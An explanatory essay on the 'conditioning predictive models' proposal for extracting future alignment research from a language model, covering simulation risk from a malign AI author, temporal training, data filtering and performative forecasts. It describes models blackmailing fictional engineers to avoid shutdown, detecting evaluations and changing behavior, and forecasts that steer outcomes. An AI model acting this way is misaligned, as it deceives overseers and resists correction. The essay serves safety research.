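# Asking a predictive model for a future alignment paper: safety and competitiveness

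## The request, and whether a model would answer it about the future

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people in charge of them. Researchers publish much of this work on the Alignment Forum, a public website. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of its training, a large language model learns to predict how documents continue. Conditioning predictive models is a proposal to use a very good predictor of this kind for alignment research. Researchers would give it the top of an Alignment Forum page dated 2050, let it write the rest, and read the result today.

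*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the 2050 page as an example of what one could ask for. Many people in the field fear that companies will build AI systems too powerful to correct before anyone knows how to make them safe. A good forecast of the missing research would let people read in an afternoon what might otherwise take decades to work out. Hubinger and colleagues use alignment research only as an example, and expect the same difficulties with any equally hard task.

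### The predictor and its camera

A predictive model, or predictor, outputs the observations it expects and has no other goal. It also optimizes each prediction separately, so it does not write something odd in the first paragraph to make the second easier to predict.

The model predicts a record of the world, not the world directly. The paper calls the process that makes this record the camera. For a language model, the camera is everything between an event and the training data: somebody writes about the event, the page goes online, a scraper copies it, a filter keeps it or throws it out, and software cuts the text into tokens, the word fragments that models read. A prediction can only contain what could pass through this chain.

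Conditioning means giving the model something to take as observed, by a prompt or by fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), and sampling what it expects to follow. The authors picture this as inference in two directions. The model goes back from the observation to the states of the world that would probably have produced it, then forward from those states to more text:

P(text | observation) = Σ P(text | world, observation) × P(world | observation)

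The sum is over possible worlds, and a world gets more weight if it was more likely beforehand and more likely to produce the observation. News that somebody will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow is strong evidence that the treasure is in the ground today. Similarly, a forum page from 2050 implies some course of events between now and then, which the model has to fill in.

How a model fills in what a prompt leaves out depends on what it knows, and the user may not see the difference. The paper's example is a prompt in which Hubinger moves away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about him might infer that he wanted to be near his family, while one that also knows he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there had been an earthquake.

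### A paper that claims to solve the problem

The user would like to condition on a correct solution to alignment, but can condition only on a document that presents itself as one. This kind of condition is called an observation conditional. The limit comes from an unsolved problem that Paul Christiano and colleagues named eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, a model predicts the footage from a camera in a vault that holds a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the footage looks the same as if nothing had happened. The model may well represent the theft internally, since it needs a good model of the vault to predict the footage, but nobody has a dependable way to extract that information. The user can therefore condition on footage that shows a diamond, but not on the diamond being in the vault.

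Some invented figures show how much this matters for a paper. Suppose the model gives a 1 percent chance that researchers will have solved alignment by 2050. If they have, a paper called "A full solution" certainly exists. If they have not, someone publishes a mistaken paper with that title in 20 percent of cases. Given the title alone, the paper is correct with probability 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2), or about 5 percent. If the model is also given that ten leading researchers signed endorsements of the paper, and such an endorsed paper exists in 80 percent of cases where alignment has been solved and 0.4 percent of cases where it has not, the probability rises to about 67 percent.

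That is a large gain from one extra line in the prompt, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest several similar additions, such as that the post is still up on later days, that it did not appear on April 1, and that other sites carry detailed technical analyses of it. But the remaining third consists of worlds in which ten competent people were wrong or somebody fooled them, and more endorsements do little to rule out a deception that would fool everyone.

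### Where the idea came from

The proposal began in 2022 with a short forum post by Evan Hubinger. He imagined a language model that stayed a good model of the world whatever it was conditioned on, and asked whether different conditions could reveal if Alice, a seemingly helpful character in its text, was deceptive. Adam Jermyn replied with *Conditioning Generative Models*, which moved from testing Alice to using the model to produce research. One of Jermyn's prompts describes a world that bans work on more capable machine learning in the year 2000, spends 2 percent of its income on alignment, and continues both policies until 4000, when its researchers publish a textbook. The prompt ends where the textbook begins. Jermyn proposed sampling several textbooks from slightly different histories, comparing them, and running their proofs through a proof checker in the real world. For formal proofs,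 this last step avoids the limit of observation conditionals, because the check happens outside the predicted world. More posts followed between July and September 2022. The paper followed in January 2023, with Johannes Treutlein, Rubi Hudson and Kate Woolverton as co-authors, and also appeared as a sequence of forum posts.

The paper includes small trials with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time. Given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote an evasive essay that first denied that any single solution existed, then recommended defining the system's goals. When the prompt also had "ARC Technical Report" before the title, its output announced a full solution and outlined a report on it, but the outline was no more specific than "a set of principles and strategies". ARC is the Alignment Research Center, the group behind the diamond example.

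The paper prints the first sample obtained in each case. It originally included another example, with a future date in place of the ARC label, but this was removed after further tests did not convincingly show that the effect was real. The remaining evidence is two samples from one model that OpenAI had already fine-tuned to be helpful. These samples make it plausible that a prompt changes which kind of document the model continues, but they don't show whether the ideas in the document get any better, and the ARC sample contains no ideas to judge.

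### Text from 2050, or text about 2050

The abandoned example points to the first obstacle. Every training document dated 2050 was written in the past, by someone such as a novelist, a forecaster or a consultant writing a scenario. A model trained on such documents may continue a 2050 heading with another story, forecast or scenario. The imagined world behind such an answer is called a counterfactual present, a version of today in which the requested text already exists.

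Suppose the model expects a hundred present-day texts that carry a 2050 date for every real document from 2050. To predict well, it should then write a present-day text about 99 times in 100 when given that date. The model has some reason to expect documents later than any it has seen, because developers do train a model on text up to 2021 and then fine-tune it on text from 2022. If it has instead learned a camera that stops at a fixed date, it expects no real documents from 2050.

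In a test to see which it was, a GPT-3.5 model judged whether excerpts from newspaper articles, shown under various dates, were authentic. The model often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted under an earlier date, even when nothing in the text tied it to a year. It may have had some sense of which dates were in the future, but its answers were inconsistent. It could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted reports of midterm election victories in years without midterms and of snow in New York in July. The paper concludes only weakly that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. It also reports that the model kept using "today" for its own time when told to write from a later one.

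They saw some benefit in having the model predict only the present. The future may hold powerful AIs whose writing nobody should read, and this restriction avoids some of that risk. On the other hand, the model will then only produce what somebody could plausibly write now. A full solution to alignment would also be so surprising today that the most likely explanation might be sinister, such as a malign AI at work. The model might equally infer a less worrying explanation, that alignment research had started earlier and got further. They took no position on whether the present or the future was the better target.

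Later work has better tests than the newspaper test of whether models separate past from future. Price, Panickssery and colleagues found that simple classifiers reading a model's internal activations could distinguish past events from future ones with 90 percent accuracy, so the distinction does exist inside the models. Changing where that boundary falls is harder. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether the next word was "was" or something like "is" or "will". Across 13 pre-trained models, the year at which the past tense gave way to the present or future was on average within ten months of the end of the training data. The researchers then told a small fine-tuned model that the current year was a different one, trying 351 years between 1900 and 2250. The model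 stated the new year correctly 94.6 percent of the time, but its tenses shifted to match only 1.7 percent of the time. Among nine more models from two recent families, the best shifted its tenses 53.3 percent of the time and the rest less than 40 percent, with no steady improvement by size.

This is discouraging for the 2050 request, and it fits the old observation about "today". A model could put 2050 at the top of the page and still write about the 2030s as years to come. Changing the model's weights worked better than prompting. Van Adrichem and colleagues directly edited the associations between years and tenses and got within six years of the target in all eight cases, though the year the model stated did not change. So the way to get a model to write from the future is probably to change its training, as both remedies in the 2023 paper do.

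### Training in order of time

One remedy is to train the model on documents in chronological order. At each step it has seen only earlier text and has to predict later text, as it would for the 2050 page. Hubinger and colleagues themselves note that if the data have no gaps in time, the model trains only on very short forecasts, and if the data come in large blocks with gaps between them, it gets few forecasts to train on.

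*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 114 monthly collections of web pages in order, from May 2013 to July 2024. Each training step covered about a month, while a page from 2050 lies about 280 months beyond the end of 2026. The models also forgot the older months badly unless the researchers kept mixing old data back in. Mixing helps the model but breaks the strict chronological order, so part of each step is no longer a forecast.

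*Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026) trained small models on records of 25,000 invented people whose employers, cities and studies changed between 2000 and 2024. Some models were trained on the records in chronological order and others in shuffled order. The chronological models retained facts from the latest period but lost earlier ones, and they made little use of the year in the question. In ordered data, a person's neighboring records mostly agree, so the year adds almost nothing to the prediction and the model learns to make little use of it. Adding "In 2050" to a prompt would therefore have little effect on such a model. Shuffled training places conflicting records of the same person side by side, so the model has to use the year to predict them correctly.

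These models had at most 682 million parameters and were trained on artificial biographies. Predicting real text may more often require keeping track of time. Zhao and Zhu also found that shuffling data from the distant past while keeping the recent years in order preserved both kinds of knowledge. This compromise might suit a forecaster better than strict order.

Training order leaves a trace that a model could in principle use. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2026) could tell from a model's activations, with about 90 percent accuracy, whether it had learned about something early or late in training. But knowing about the last months before the cutoff is different from doing well on the years after it. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that models' performance drops more when they train on past text and are tested on future text than the other way around.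 *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models of nineteenth-century Polish, cites a 2021 result that making a model larger does not by itself fix the loss on later text.

### Genuine dates and addresses

The other remedy is to label every training document with its true date and web address, then prompt with the Alignment Forum's address and a date in 2050. The odds above were a hundred present-day texts to one real document because anyone can type "2050" at the top of a story. The developers attach the labels, so a story's author can't fake one. If false labels are rare enough to reduce the hundred to 0.01, the odds become 100 to 1 in favor of the real document. The remedy doesn't help if the model only predicts data collected up to a fixed date before 2050, because every 2050 label must then be an error.

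The developers must therefore keep the labels accurate throughout training, and Hubinger and colleagues wanted them to commit to this as visibly as possible. They argued that a false label in the prompt does no harm if the training data contained none. But a label is just another observation, so the model may still assign some probability to its being false.

Labels of this kind have practical uses in speeding up training and steering a model's output. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the web address in front of each document for the first 90 percent of training. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model matched a standard one with a third less data, and starting a prompt with Wikipedia's address made its output less toxic. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that only addresses sped up training, while *Beyond URLs* (2025)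 found that other labels did too if they were fine-grained. However, in experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring a document's hidden type from a short prompt.

So a developer might well adopt source labels anyway, and the remedy would then take little extra work. But the labels seem mainly to sort documents into groups, since scrambled addresses also worked in training. Gao and colleagues also steered their model with addresses they had made up, such as factquizmaster.com, which improved its answers to general-knowledge questions. A model that responds to an invented quiz site is relying on the address's resemblance to others. A forum address with a 2050 date might similarly produce a text that resembles forum posts and writing about 2050, which is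 the counterfactual present again. These experiments used labels for source, topic and quality, and did not test a date beyond the training data.

### Whether there is a world inside to condition on

Both remedies assume that the model infers where its data come from. A reader of the first forum post in the sequence questioned this, calling the picture of a network of world states an extremely strong claim and asking why anyone should find it compelling. A co-author replied that they did not expect the model to contain a literal network or perform literal backward inference; these were ways to think about what a predictor might do. Another reader objected that a language model won't necessarily have any notion of a camera unless its developers build or teach one. Under Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models*, a commenter had already pointed to AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes without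 simulating how proteins fold.

The paper argues that what people write depends on their surroundings, so a model that predicts text well enough must represent more than a single writer. It would represent the writer's immediate circumstances in detail and remote events roughly. This is a good argument that the model needs a lot of information about the world, but a weaker one that it would predict how that world would change over two decades of research, since nothing in ordinary pre-training rewards it for doing so.

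The tense experiments give the skeptics some support, since the models may rely more on memorized pairings of years and tenses than on a sense of the present. van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each year occurred with each tense in the training data of two models, and the counts alone nearly reproduced the models' behavior. They also found a single direction in one model's activations that controls the tense, and in the early layers it responds even to four-digit numbers that are not dates.

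Models with early cutoffs would allow a more direct test. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes a series of models, one for each year from 1999 to 2024. *Wieszcz-XIX* mentions two projects that go back further, one with models whose cutoffs range from 1913 to 1946 and one with a model trained only on English text from before 1913. One could give the 1999 model a heading dated 2010 and see whether the article it writes still describes the world of 1999 or tries to describe how the world had changed by 2010.

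## When the most likely author is a malign AI

A model that does write from the standpoint of 2050 also has to infer who wrote the page, and the author may not be human. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to chess. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game implied exceptional human players, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a machine. As AI systems get better at research, a request for an outstanding paper will similarly point to an AI author.

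GPT-3.5 showed a small sign of predicting an AI author. Given the title "The future of AI", it wrote a bland article about jobs and misuse that ended with the line "This article was written by an AI writer." But its fine-tuning may have inclined it to mention AI regardless of what it inferred about the article.

A malign AI is a capable system with harmful aims that would shape its text to manipulate whoever reads it. Suppose such an AI has taken over its world. It could easily fake a few decades of alignment research, and doing so could gain it influence in any other world where people ask a predictor for that research and build what the answer describes. The predictor could imitate this AI without having seen examples of one in its training data and without being superintelligent. It would only have to assign some probability to such an AI existing and predict reasonably well what it would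 publish. Even an imperfect imitation would be a bad source of advice, as would a human researcher doing their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write.

### How an unlikely request changes the odds

Simulation risk is the chance that the predicted text is what a malign AI would have written. Lucassen and co-authors (2022), in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, work it out with Bayes' rule. Let m be the probability the model gives, before reading the prompt, to a malign AI already existing. Let c be the probability that people would meet the condition in the prompt without any AI interfering. If a malign AI would always fake the condition, then

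P(malign | condition) = m / (m + (1 − m)c)

The numbers that follow are illustrations, not estimates for any real model. If m is 1 percent and people would meet the condition 10 percent of the time (c = 10 percent), the simulation risk is about 9 percent. It rises to about 50 percent at c = 1 percent and about 91 percent at c = 0.1 percent. The risk rises because far fewer human histories fit the prompt, while the initial probability of a malign AI stays the same.

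The 50 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that the AI would always fake the condition. Some malign AIs may not care about predictors in other worlds, or may not guess what people will ask them. If the AI produced the requested observations only one time in ten, the figure would fall to about 9 percent. A commenter on the post suggested drawing the condition at random from a list, so that the AI could not know which one to fake. A reply considered four mutually exclusive events, each with a one in eight chance of happening. If the prompt says that a randomly chosen one of them happened, the AI guesses correctly one time in four, so the odds of manipulation double. They also double if the prompt says only that one of the four happened, which has a probability of one half. In this example, randomizing gained nothing over asking for something less specific.

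A malign AI could also arise between now and the requested date. If the chance is 3 percent a year, it is about 14 percent over 5 years and 53 percent over 25. A nearer date reduces this risk but leaves people less time to do the work, so c falls and the first risk grows.

### Worlds where AI comes more slowly

Instead of a nearer date, one can ask for a future in which nobody can build powerful AI for a while. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on a disaster that destroys chip factories, a solar flare, a collapse of supply chains, or a nuclear war that leaves enough alignment researchers alive to continue their work. Such a condition lowers the yearly risk of a new AI. It does not lower m, because an AI that already exists could fabricate reports of the disaster. The condition also lowers c.

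Whether including the disaster lowers the total risk depends on the probability the model assigns to it. For a request 25 years ahead, with m at 1 percent and a yearly risk of 3 percent, the total risk is about 54 percent, ignoring how unlikely the paper itself is. Including a disaster that the model gives a 5 percent chance, and that cuts the yearly risk to 0.3 percent, lowers the total to about 23 percent. If the model gives the same disaster only a 0.5 percent chance, the total rises to about 69 percent. A user who thinks nuclear war is fairly likely could therefore raise the risk by including it, if the model predicts international politics better and assigns war a much lower probability.

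Jermyn's textbook from the year 4000 takes the idea much further, since it requires a ban on machine learning research to last two thousand years. A commenter under *Conditioning Generative Models* doubted that people would be behind such a history. The commenter thought it more likely that a malign AI had taken over a few years ago and was now putting the world through "weird dances" so that somebody would simulate it and copy its work. The commenter drew on the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The Solomonoff prior is a theoretical rule that gives more probability to data that shorter programs can produce. The worry is that some short programs contain agents who shape the output to influence whoever relies on the rule. Jermyn answered that a language model gets its prior from its training data and that there is no reason to expect it to favor short descriptions. He also asked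 why a scheming AI should be a more likely explanation than people doing something strange.

Jermyn seems right about the Solomonoff prior, but the commenter's worry doesn't depend on it. The staged history becomes more likely than the real one once c drops below roughly m. If the ban had an even chance of surviving each century, its chance of lasting twenty centuries would be about one in a million. But the story begins in 2000, so the relevant m is the chance that a malign AI was already in hiding then, which could be even smaller than one in a million. The commenter wanted to stay with worlds that are reasonably probable given the present, which is safer when nobody knows c or m.

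The textbook prompt also contradicts a model's recent training data, which includes 25 years of records in which no such ban happened. The model could predict text as if the imagined past were real, or it could treat the prompt as fiction or the evidence as tampered with.

### Models that know only the past

Developers could avoid that contradiction by training the model only on old text and asking it about the years between the end of its data and the present. This lowers m itself, because a model whose data stop in 2015 has much less reason to believe that a malign superintelligence already exists. Hubinger and colleagues expected such a model to be weaker, since it has less to learn from and can answer fewer questions.

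Several groups have since trained models on historical text, for other reasons. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a model of the same design on modern web pages, using the same amount of computation. The historical model did worse on average, and leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed only about half of the gap. The team attributes some of the rest to poor scans and a different mix of subjects. Current systems score much higher on the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past. The conversational version of talkie scored 22.6, while Kimi K3, a recent general model, scored 94.4.

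A strict cutoff is also hard to enforce. Talkie can state that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and name New Deal laws. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, removed library stamps, catalog numbers and web code from their scans, but still describe a complete cleanup as difficult. Their filtering largely worked, since their model's surprisal rose for events after its cutoff while a modern model's stayed comparatively flat. A few leaked facts about Roosevelt would do no harm in a predictor, but a few documents about the AI systems of 2026 would undo some of the reduction in m in a model meant to stop in 2015.

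A model with a 1930 cutoff is of little use for alignment research because its training data contains nothing about digital computers. The relevant models would have cutoffs between 2000 and the early 2020s. Luo and colleagues count three such families, with a new cutoff every year, and the largest of these models has 4 billion parameters. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model at the level of GPT-3.5. A model at that level answered the request for a full alignment solution with an evasive essay.

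### Taking AI-written text out of the data

Another way to keep recent knowledge is to train on new text but remove everything written by an AI. The training data would include a great deal about AIs but nothing written by one, so the model might learn that its camera does not pick up AI text. This leaves m and c unchanged but lowers the chance that a malign AI could get its writing in front of the camera, so it affects the same assumption as the one-in-ten example.

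The filter would have to be nearly perfect, because a model won't learn that AI text never appears if some of it gets through. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate from more than five million web pages dated 2019 to 2026 that about 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. That share was almost zero before 2022 and has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. Keeping only the best-connected sites would help but wouldn't be enough, since the share was still 11.6 percent for the few hundred most central domains.

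Their detectors make mistakes, and one caught only about 15 percent of AI text in languages other than English. The researchers could correct for such errors because they were estimating a total, but a developer deleting pages has to be right about each one. If a filter caught 95 percent of the affected pages and wrongly removed none, about 1.6 percent of the remaining pages would still contain AI text. The developer would also have to decide what to do with the many pages that a person wrote and an AI polished.

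Text that gets through may pass on harmful traits even if its subject matter looks harmless. *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) reports on experiments in which models picked up violent tendencies from another model's output. The training data contained no references to violence, so searching for dangerous topics would not have found those documents.

Even a filter that detected AI-written text perfectly would let through pages that a malign AI had persuaded people to write. Hubinger and colleagues call this gap perhaps the most fatal one. Old text is better in this respect, because an AI built in 2030 could not have influenced what people wrote in 2015.

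### Expecting better AIs

If the predicted author were a well-aligned AI, it would do no harm. One could therefore condition the model on a future in which the major companies all build AI by some safer method. This lowers the share of malign AIs, both among those that might exist now and among those that might come later.

The condition also requires somebody to know a safer method, and anyone who knew one could use it. Hubinger and colleagues reply that a prompt can describe a world with better coordination and more testing than the real one. They consider the condition most useful as a backstop, in case an attempt to exclude AIs from the predicted world fails. Like any condition, this one makes c smaller. If the model gives the method almost no chance of working, it will treat a report of success as a mistake or a deception.

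Training could shift the model's expectations without this drawback. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They then had the models choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in invented situations, such as whether to build a successor that served its developers' goals or the model's own.

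| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to make models choose worse, and adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. The evidence that extra stories about misaligned AI do harm is weaker, because the effect disappeared on the held-out questions. After the same fine-tuning and with a prompt asking for good behavior, the model trained with the good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The added documents lowered the average score across seven tests of ability by at most 4 percentage points. Lucassen and co-authors had expected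 doctoring the training data to weaken the model, but this loss is fairly small.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that, in an artificial test world, bad behavior from narrow fine-tuning spread to other areas for harder-to-learn tasks only when pre-training included misaligned examples. Testing this properly in ordinary language would mean training many large models from scratch, which the paper calls too expensive.

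Anthropic suspects a similar cause for behavior in its own Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn, Hubinger and colleagues, 2026) revisits tests in which models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Gulf News, in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, quotes the company's belief that the behavior came from internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. This is a belief about the cause, whereas Tice and colleagues made a controlled comparison.

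All of this concerns how a model predicts an AI assistant will act when the prompt tells the model that it is one. Simulation risk depends instead on the probability the model gives to a hidden AI having written a page that appears to be by a person. The added documents might lower that probability too, but Tice and colleagues did not test this. A more capable predictor might also recognize the documents as planted and learn only that its developers tend to plant such stories.

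### Easier requests, and answers that a machine can check

The most direct way to use the formula is to raise c. Before asking for a solution to alignment, one could ask the model what to ask it. People are more likely to make progress on using predictors safely than to solve alignment, so a human author is more plausible for this first question. If this moved c from 1 percent to 10 percent, the risk would drop from about 50 percent to about 9 percent. The user would still have to trust the first answer, and the predicted researchers might report that they found no safe way to use the model. Research on the question today would raise c further by making a good human answer more likely.

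Splitting the problem into parts has a similar effect, because each request covers only a few years and asks for something that people could plausibly achieve in that time. But if each of ten independent requests has a 9 percent chance of returning an answer from a malign AI, the chance that at least one does is 62 percent. The total is lower if the risks are correlated. In the extreme case, the model is certain whether malign AIs are behind such answers and only the user is unsure, so the ten answers are either all safe or all unsafe. The risk then stays at 9 percent however many requests the user makes. Lucassen and co-authors point out that a malign AI could hide its traces on the internet, which would make the model less certain and the risks less correlated.

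Research that has to happen in sequence can't be divided up this way. Putting five years of predicted research in the next prompt as if it existed today, then asking for five more, conditions the model on that research appearing overnight. This is much less likely than the same research appearing over five years, and each round adds another improbable event. If the rounds were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, three in a row would have a 0.1 percent chance and a simulation risk of 91 percent, while three separate requests would carry a total risk of about 25 percent. At some point the model may correctly infer that a predictor wrote the research in its prompt, but it may assign a low probability to that predictor being safe.

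Requiring machine-checkable proofs, which Jermyn wanted in his textbook, is meant to make a malign author harmless without changing m or c. Hubinger and colleagues object that nobody knows how to state most of the useful answers formally, and that a valid proof may still contain something that manipulates the reader. A proof about an AI design also depends on assumptions, and a proof checker can't verify that a real system satisfies them.

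### Safe only if the future was already safe

Hubinger and colleagues raise a more general objection to the method. Predicting the future is fairly safe if malign AIs are unlikely to exist in it, but then people were probably going to be fine anyway. If malign AIs are likely, the prediction is dangerous exactly when people need it. Without some way around this problem, the method does not reduce the overall risk.

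It helps that researchers in the predicted world only need to write their solution down. They might finish too late to use it, or follow a plan that ruined any chance of putting it into practice, and their paper would still be useful to readers today. The predicted world therefore has to stay free of malign AI only until the paper is out, which is a weaker requirement than a good future. Lucassen and co-authors note the limitation that we get back only text. We would lose any treaty signed in the predicted world and any experience its researchers gained, except for what somebody there had put into words.

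They also compare predicting a plan with carrying it out. Suppose that the real world contains no malign AI, since otherwise all is lost in either case. Carrying out the plan succeeds with probability c. Asking the model for the result succeeds if the predicted world is free of malign AI, which has probability (1 − m)c / (m + (1 − m)c). This is larger than c when

1 − m > 1 / (2 − c)

If a plan has little hope of working, asking is better than carrying it out as long as m is below about 50 percent. For example, when m and c are both 1 percent, asking works about half the time, while carrying out the plan works 1 percent of the time. If the plan has a 90 percent chance of working, asking is better only when m is below about 9 percent.

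The gain comes from letting the model search for the rare world in which the plan worked, while a real attempt happens in only one world. The comparison probably overstates this gain, because it treats every predicted success as a correct solution, and even the endorsed paper in the earlier example was wrong a third of the time. The comparison also treats a failed plan as no better than reading a malign AI's text, although people can often try again after a plan fails.

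Oddly, the same model implies that asking for a whole plan can work better than doing the easy part first. If an easy step works 90 percent of the time, a hard one works 10 percent of the time, and m is 1 percent, then doing the easy step in reality and asking only for the hard one succeeds about 82 percent of the time. Asking for both succeeds about 90 percent of the time, because the prediction can then also come from a world in which the easy step worked.

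Lucassen and co-authors advise against asking at all when the condition's probability is below the odds of a malign AI multiplied by the odds of success by other means. If the probability of a malign AI is 1 percent and the alternative has an even chance of success, the limit is about 1 percent. If the alternative has a 90 percent chance, the limit rises to about 9 percent. They recommend staying well above the limit, because a user can't tell from the text whether they have misjudged either probability.

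## When the model figures in its own prediction

The risk calculations so far treat the model as an outside observer, but the world it predicts includes the model itself, its answers, and people who ask models for research from 2050.

### Recognizing the prompt

An Alignment Forum page dated 2050, with ten endorsements, is unlikely to appear in a scrape of the web. It is much more likely to be written as a prompt, and some prompts end up online. As with present-day texts that carry a 2050 date, if invented headings far outnumber genuine ones, the model should mostly predict whatever tends to follow an invented one. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this could be more of the prompt, such as another endorsement or instruction. Fine-tuning doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to ask the fine-tuned model a question, and the model could predict more of the question instead of an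 answer.

One could try to disguise prompts as real text, for example by training a second model to spot prompts and using only those it misses. The 2023 paper argues that this probably wouldn't work, because some facts are much easier to check than to produce. For example, RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A computer can check a proposed pair instantly by multiplying them, but nobody has published the correct pair, so a prompt written today can't include it, though a real page from 2050 might. Users could leave out all such facts and let the model fill them in, but the omissions might themselves reveal that the text is a prompt. The doubt looks better supported now than in 2023. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models can detect when someone is evaluating them and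 adjust their behavior.

The authors therefore hope for a model that recognizes the prompt and still predicts what its camera would show if the contents were real. They find this plausible but uncertain. It depends on whether the model has learned to predict one particular scrape of the web or any stream of text that resembles its training data, including what users type. Even the right camera could cause problems, because the web contains collections of prompts.

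A similar problem arises as the model writes, because it produces one token at a time and takes its earlier tokens as input. By the middle of a long paper, it is mostly conditioning on its own text. If it detects this, it may predict its own output instead of a researcher's. Any continuation is then a correct prediction, so the paper no longer has to reflect anything about the world.

Hubinger and colleagues expect companies to solve both problems anyway, since a model with either fault is useless for ordinary work. Today's assistants answer questions instead of continuing the text of the question, which partly supports this. But an assistant can answer helpfully and still treat the 2050 heading as a request for fiction.

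### A forecast that causes a bank run

A prediction can also change the outcome through the people who read it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run. In a simplified version with invented numbers, forecasts of up to 50 percent leave depositors calm, and the chance of a run is 5 percent. Any higher forecast sends them to the bank, and the chance is 98 percent. Forecasts of 5 percent and 98 percent are then both self-consistent, meaning that they are accurate once published.

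Pre-training penalizes a model by its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The expected losses are

5 percent: −0.05 ln 0.05 − 0.95 ln 0.95 ≈ 0.20

98 percent: −0.98 ln 0.98 − 0.02 ln 0.02 ≈ 0.10

A predictor that picks the self-consistent forecast with the lower expected loss will forecast the run, because the run is the more predictable outcome. This holds even if it optimizes each prediction separately, since a single forecast is enough to cause the run. An AI that maximized its long-term accuracy would have even more reason to make the world predictable, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out. The depositors' dislike of bank runs won't prevent the run, because anyone who reads "98 percent" is better off withdrawing.

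The best-scoring forecast may be inaccurate. Suppose instead that the chance of a run is 10 percent plus half the forecast. The only accurate forecast is 20 percent, which has an expected squared error of 0.16. A forecast of zero is inaccurate, because the chance of a run is then 10 percent, but its expected squared error is only 0.10. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when people's reactions are smooth and drawn at random, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 100 percent is almost never accurate once published.

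A predicted research agenda can come true in the same way. If the model writes that alignment researchers spent the 2030s on a certain approach, readers may fund that approach, and the real forum of 2050 will contain papers on it. Several different agendas could come true if predicted. The best-scoring one makes the later text easiest to predict, perhaps by leading to many similar papers, and it need not solve anything. Hubinger and colleagues note that, in the extreme, dead people are easier to predict than living ones. People would reject an agenda that visibly led to their deaths, but this only favors agendas that look good to readers, who are poor judges of the distant future.

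Training on past text neither rewards nor penalizes a model for steering outcomes with its predictions. The text existed before the model predicted it, so a model that would exploit its influence gets the same loss as one that would ignore it. What the model does once people act on its output depends on how it generalizes, and its training data include forecasters who reason about the effects of their own forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists other routes to steering, including a model that searches for the prediction with the best expected score, and selection pressures such as economic competition. Competition seems the most immediate concern, because a company that kept whichever model had the best live record might unknowingly favor one whose forecasts had caused the outcomes they predicted.

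### Leaving the forecast unread

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a counterfactual oracle, an AI that answers as if nobody will read the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a subsystem that occasionally erases the answer before users see it. The oracle always gives the answer that best predicts what happens when it is erased. If the chance of a bank run without any published forecast is 20 percent, the oracle reports 20 percent and gains nothing by announcing 98. It can also warn of an event that people then prevent.

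Hubinger and colleagues adapt this to prompts. The prompt describes people who have promised to leave the output unread if a random number generator produces a certain number, and then reports that the number came up. Without the random draw, ignoring a powerful predictor would be strange, and the model might infer that a malign AI had taken over. The model could still infer that such an AI faked the draw, so an unlikely draw raises the simulation risk like any other unlikely condition. If the model gives malign AI a 1 percent chance, a coin toss raises the risk only to about 2 percent, but people must leave half of the real answers unread for the promise to be genuine.

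Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that the oracle describes the wrong world, one where nobody reads its answer, even though users ask because they intend to read it. This is a serious objection to a bank forecast, which becomes wrong when the newspaper prints it. It matters less for research, because a good idea remains good even if it comes from a world where nobody read the forecast.

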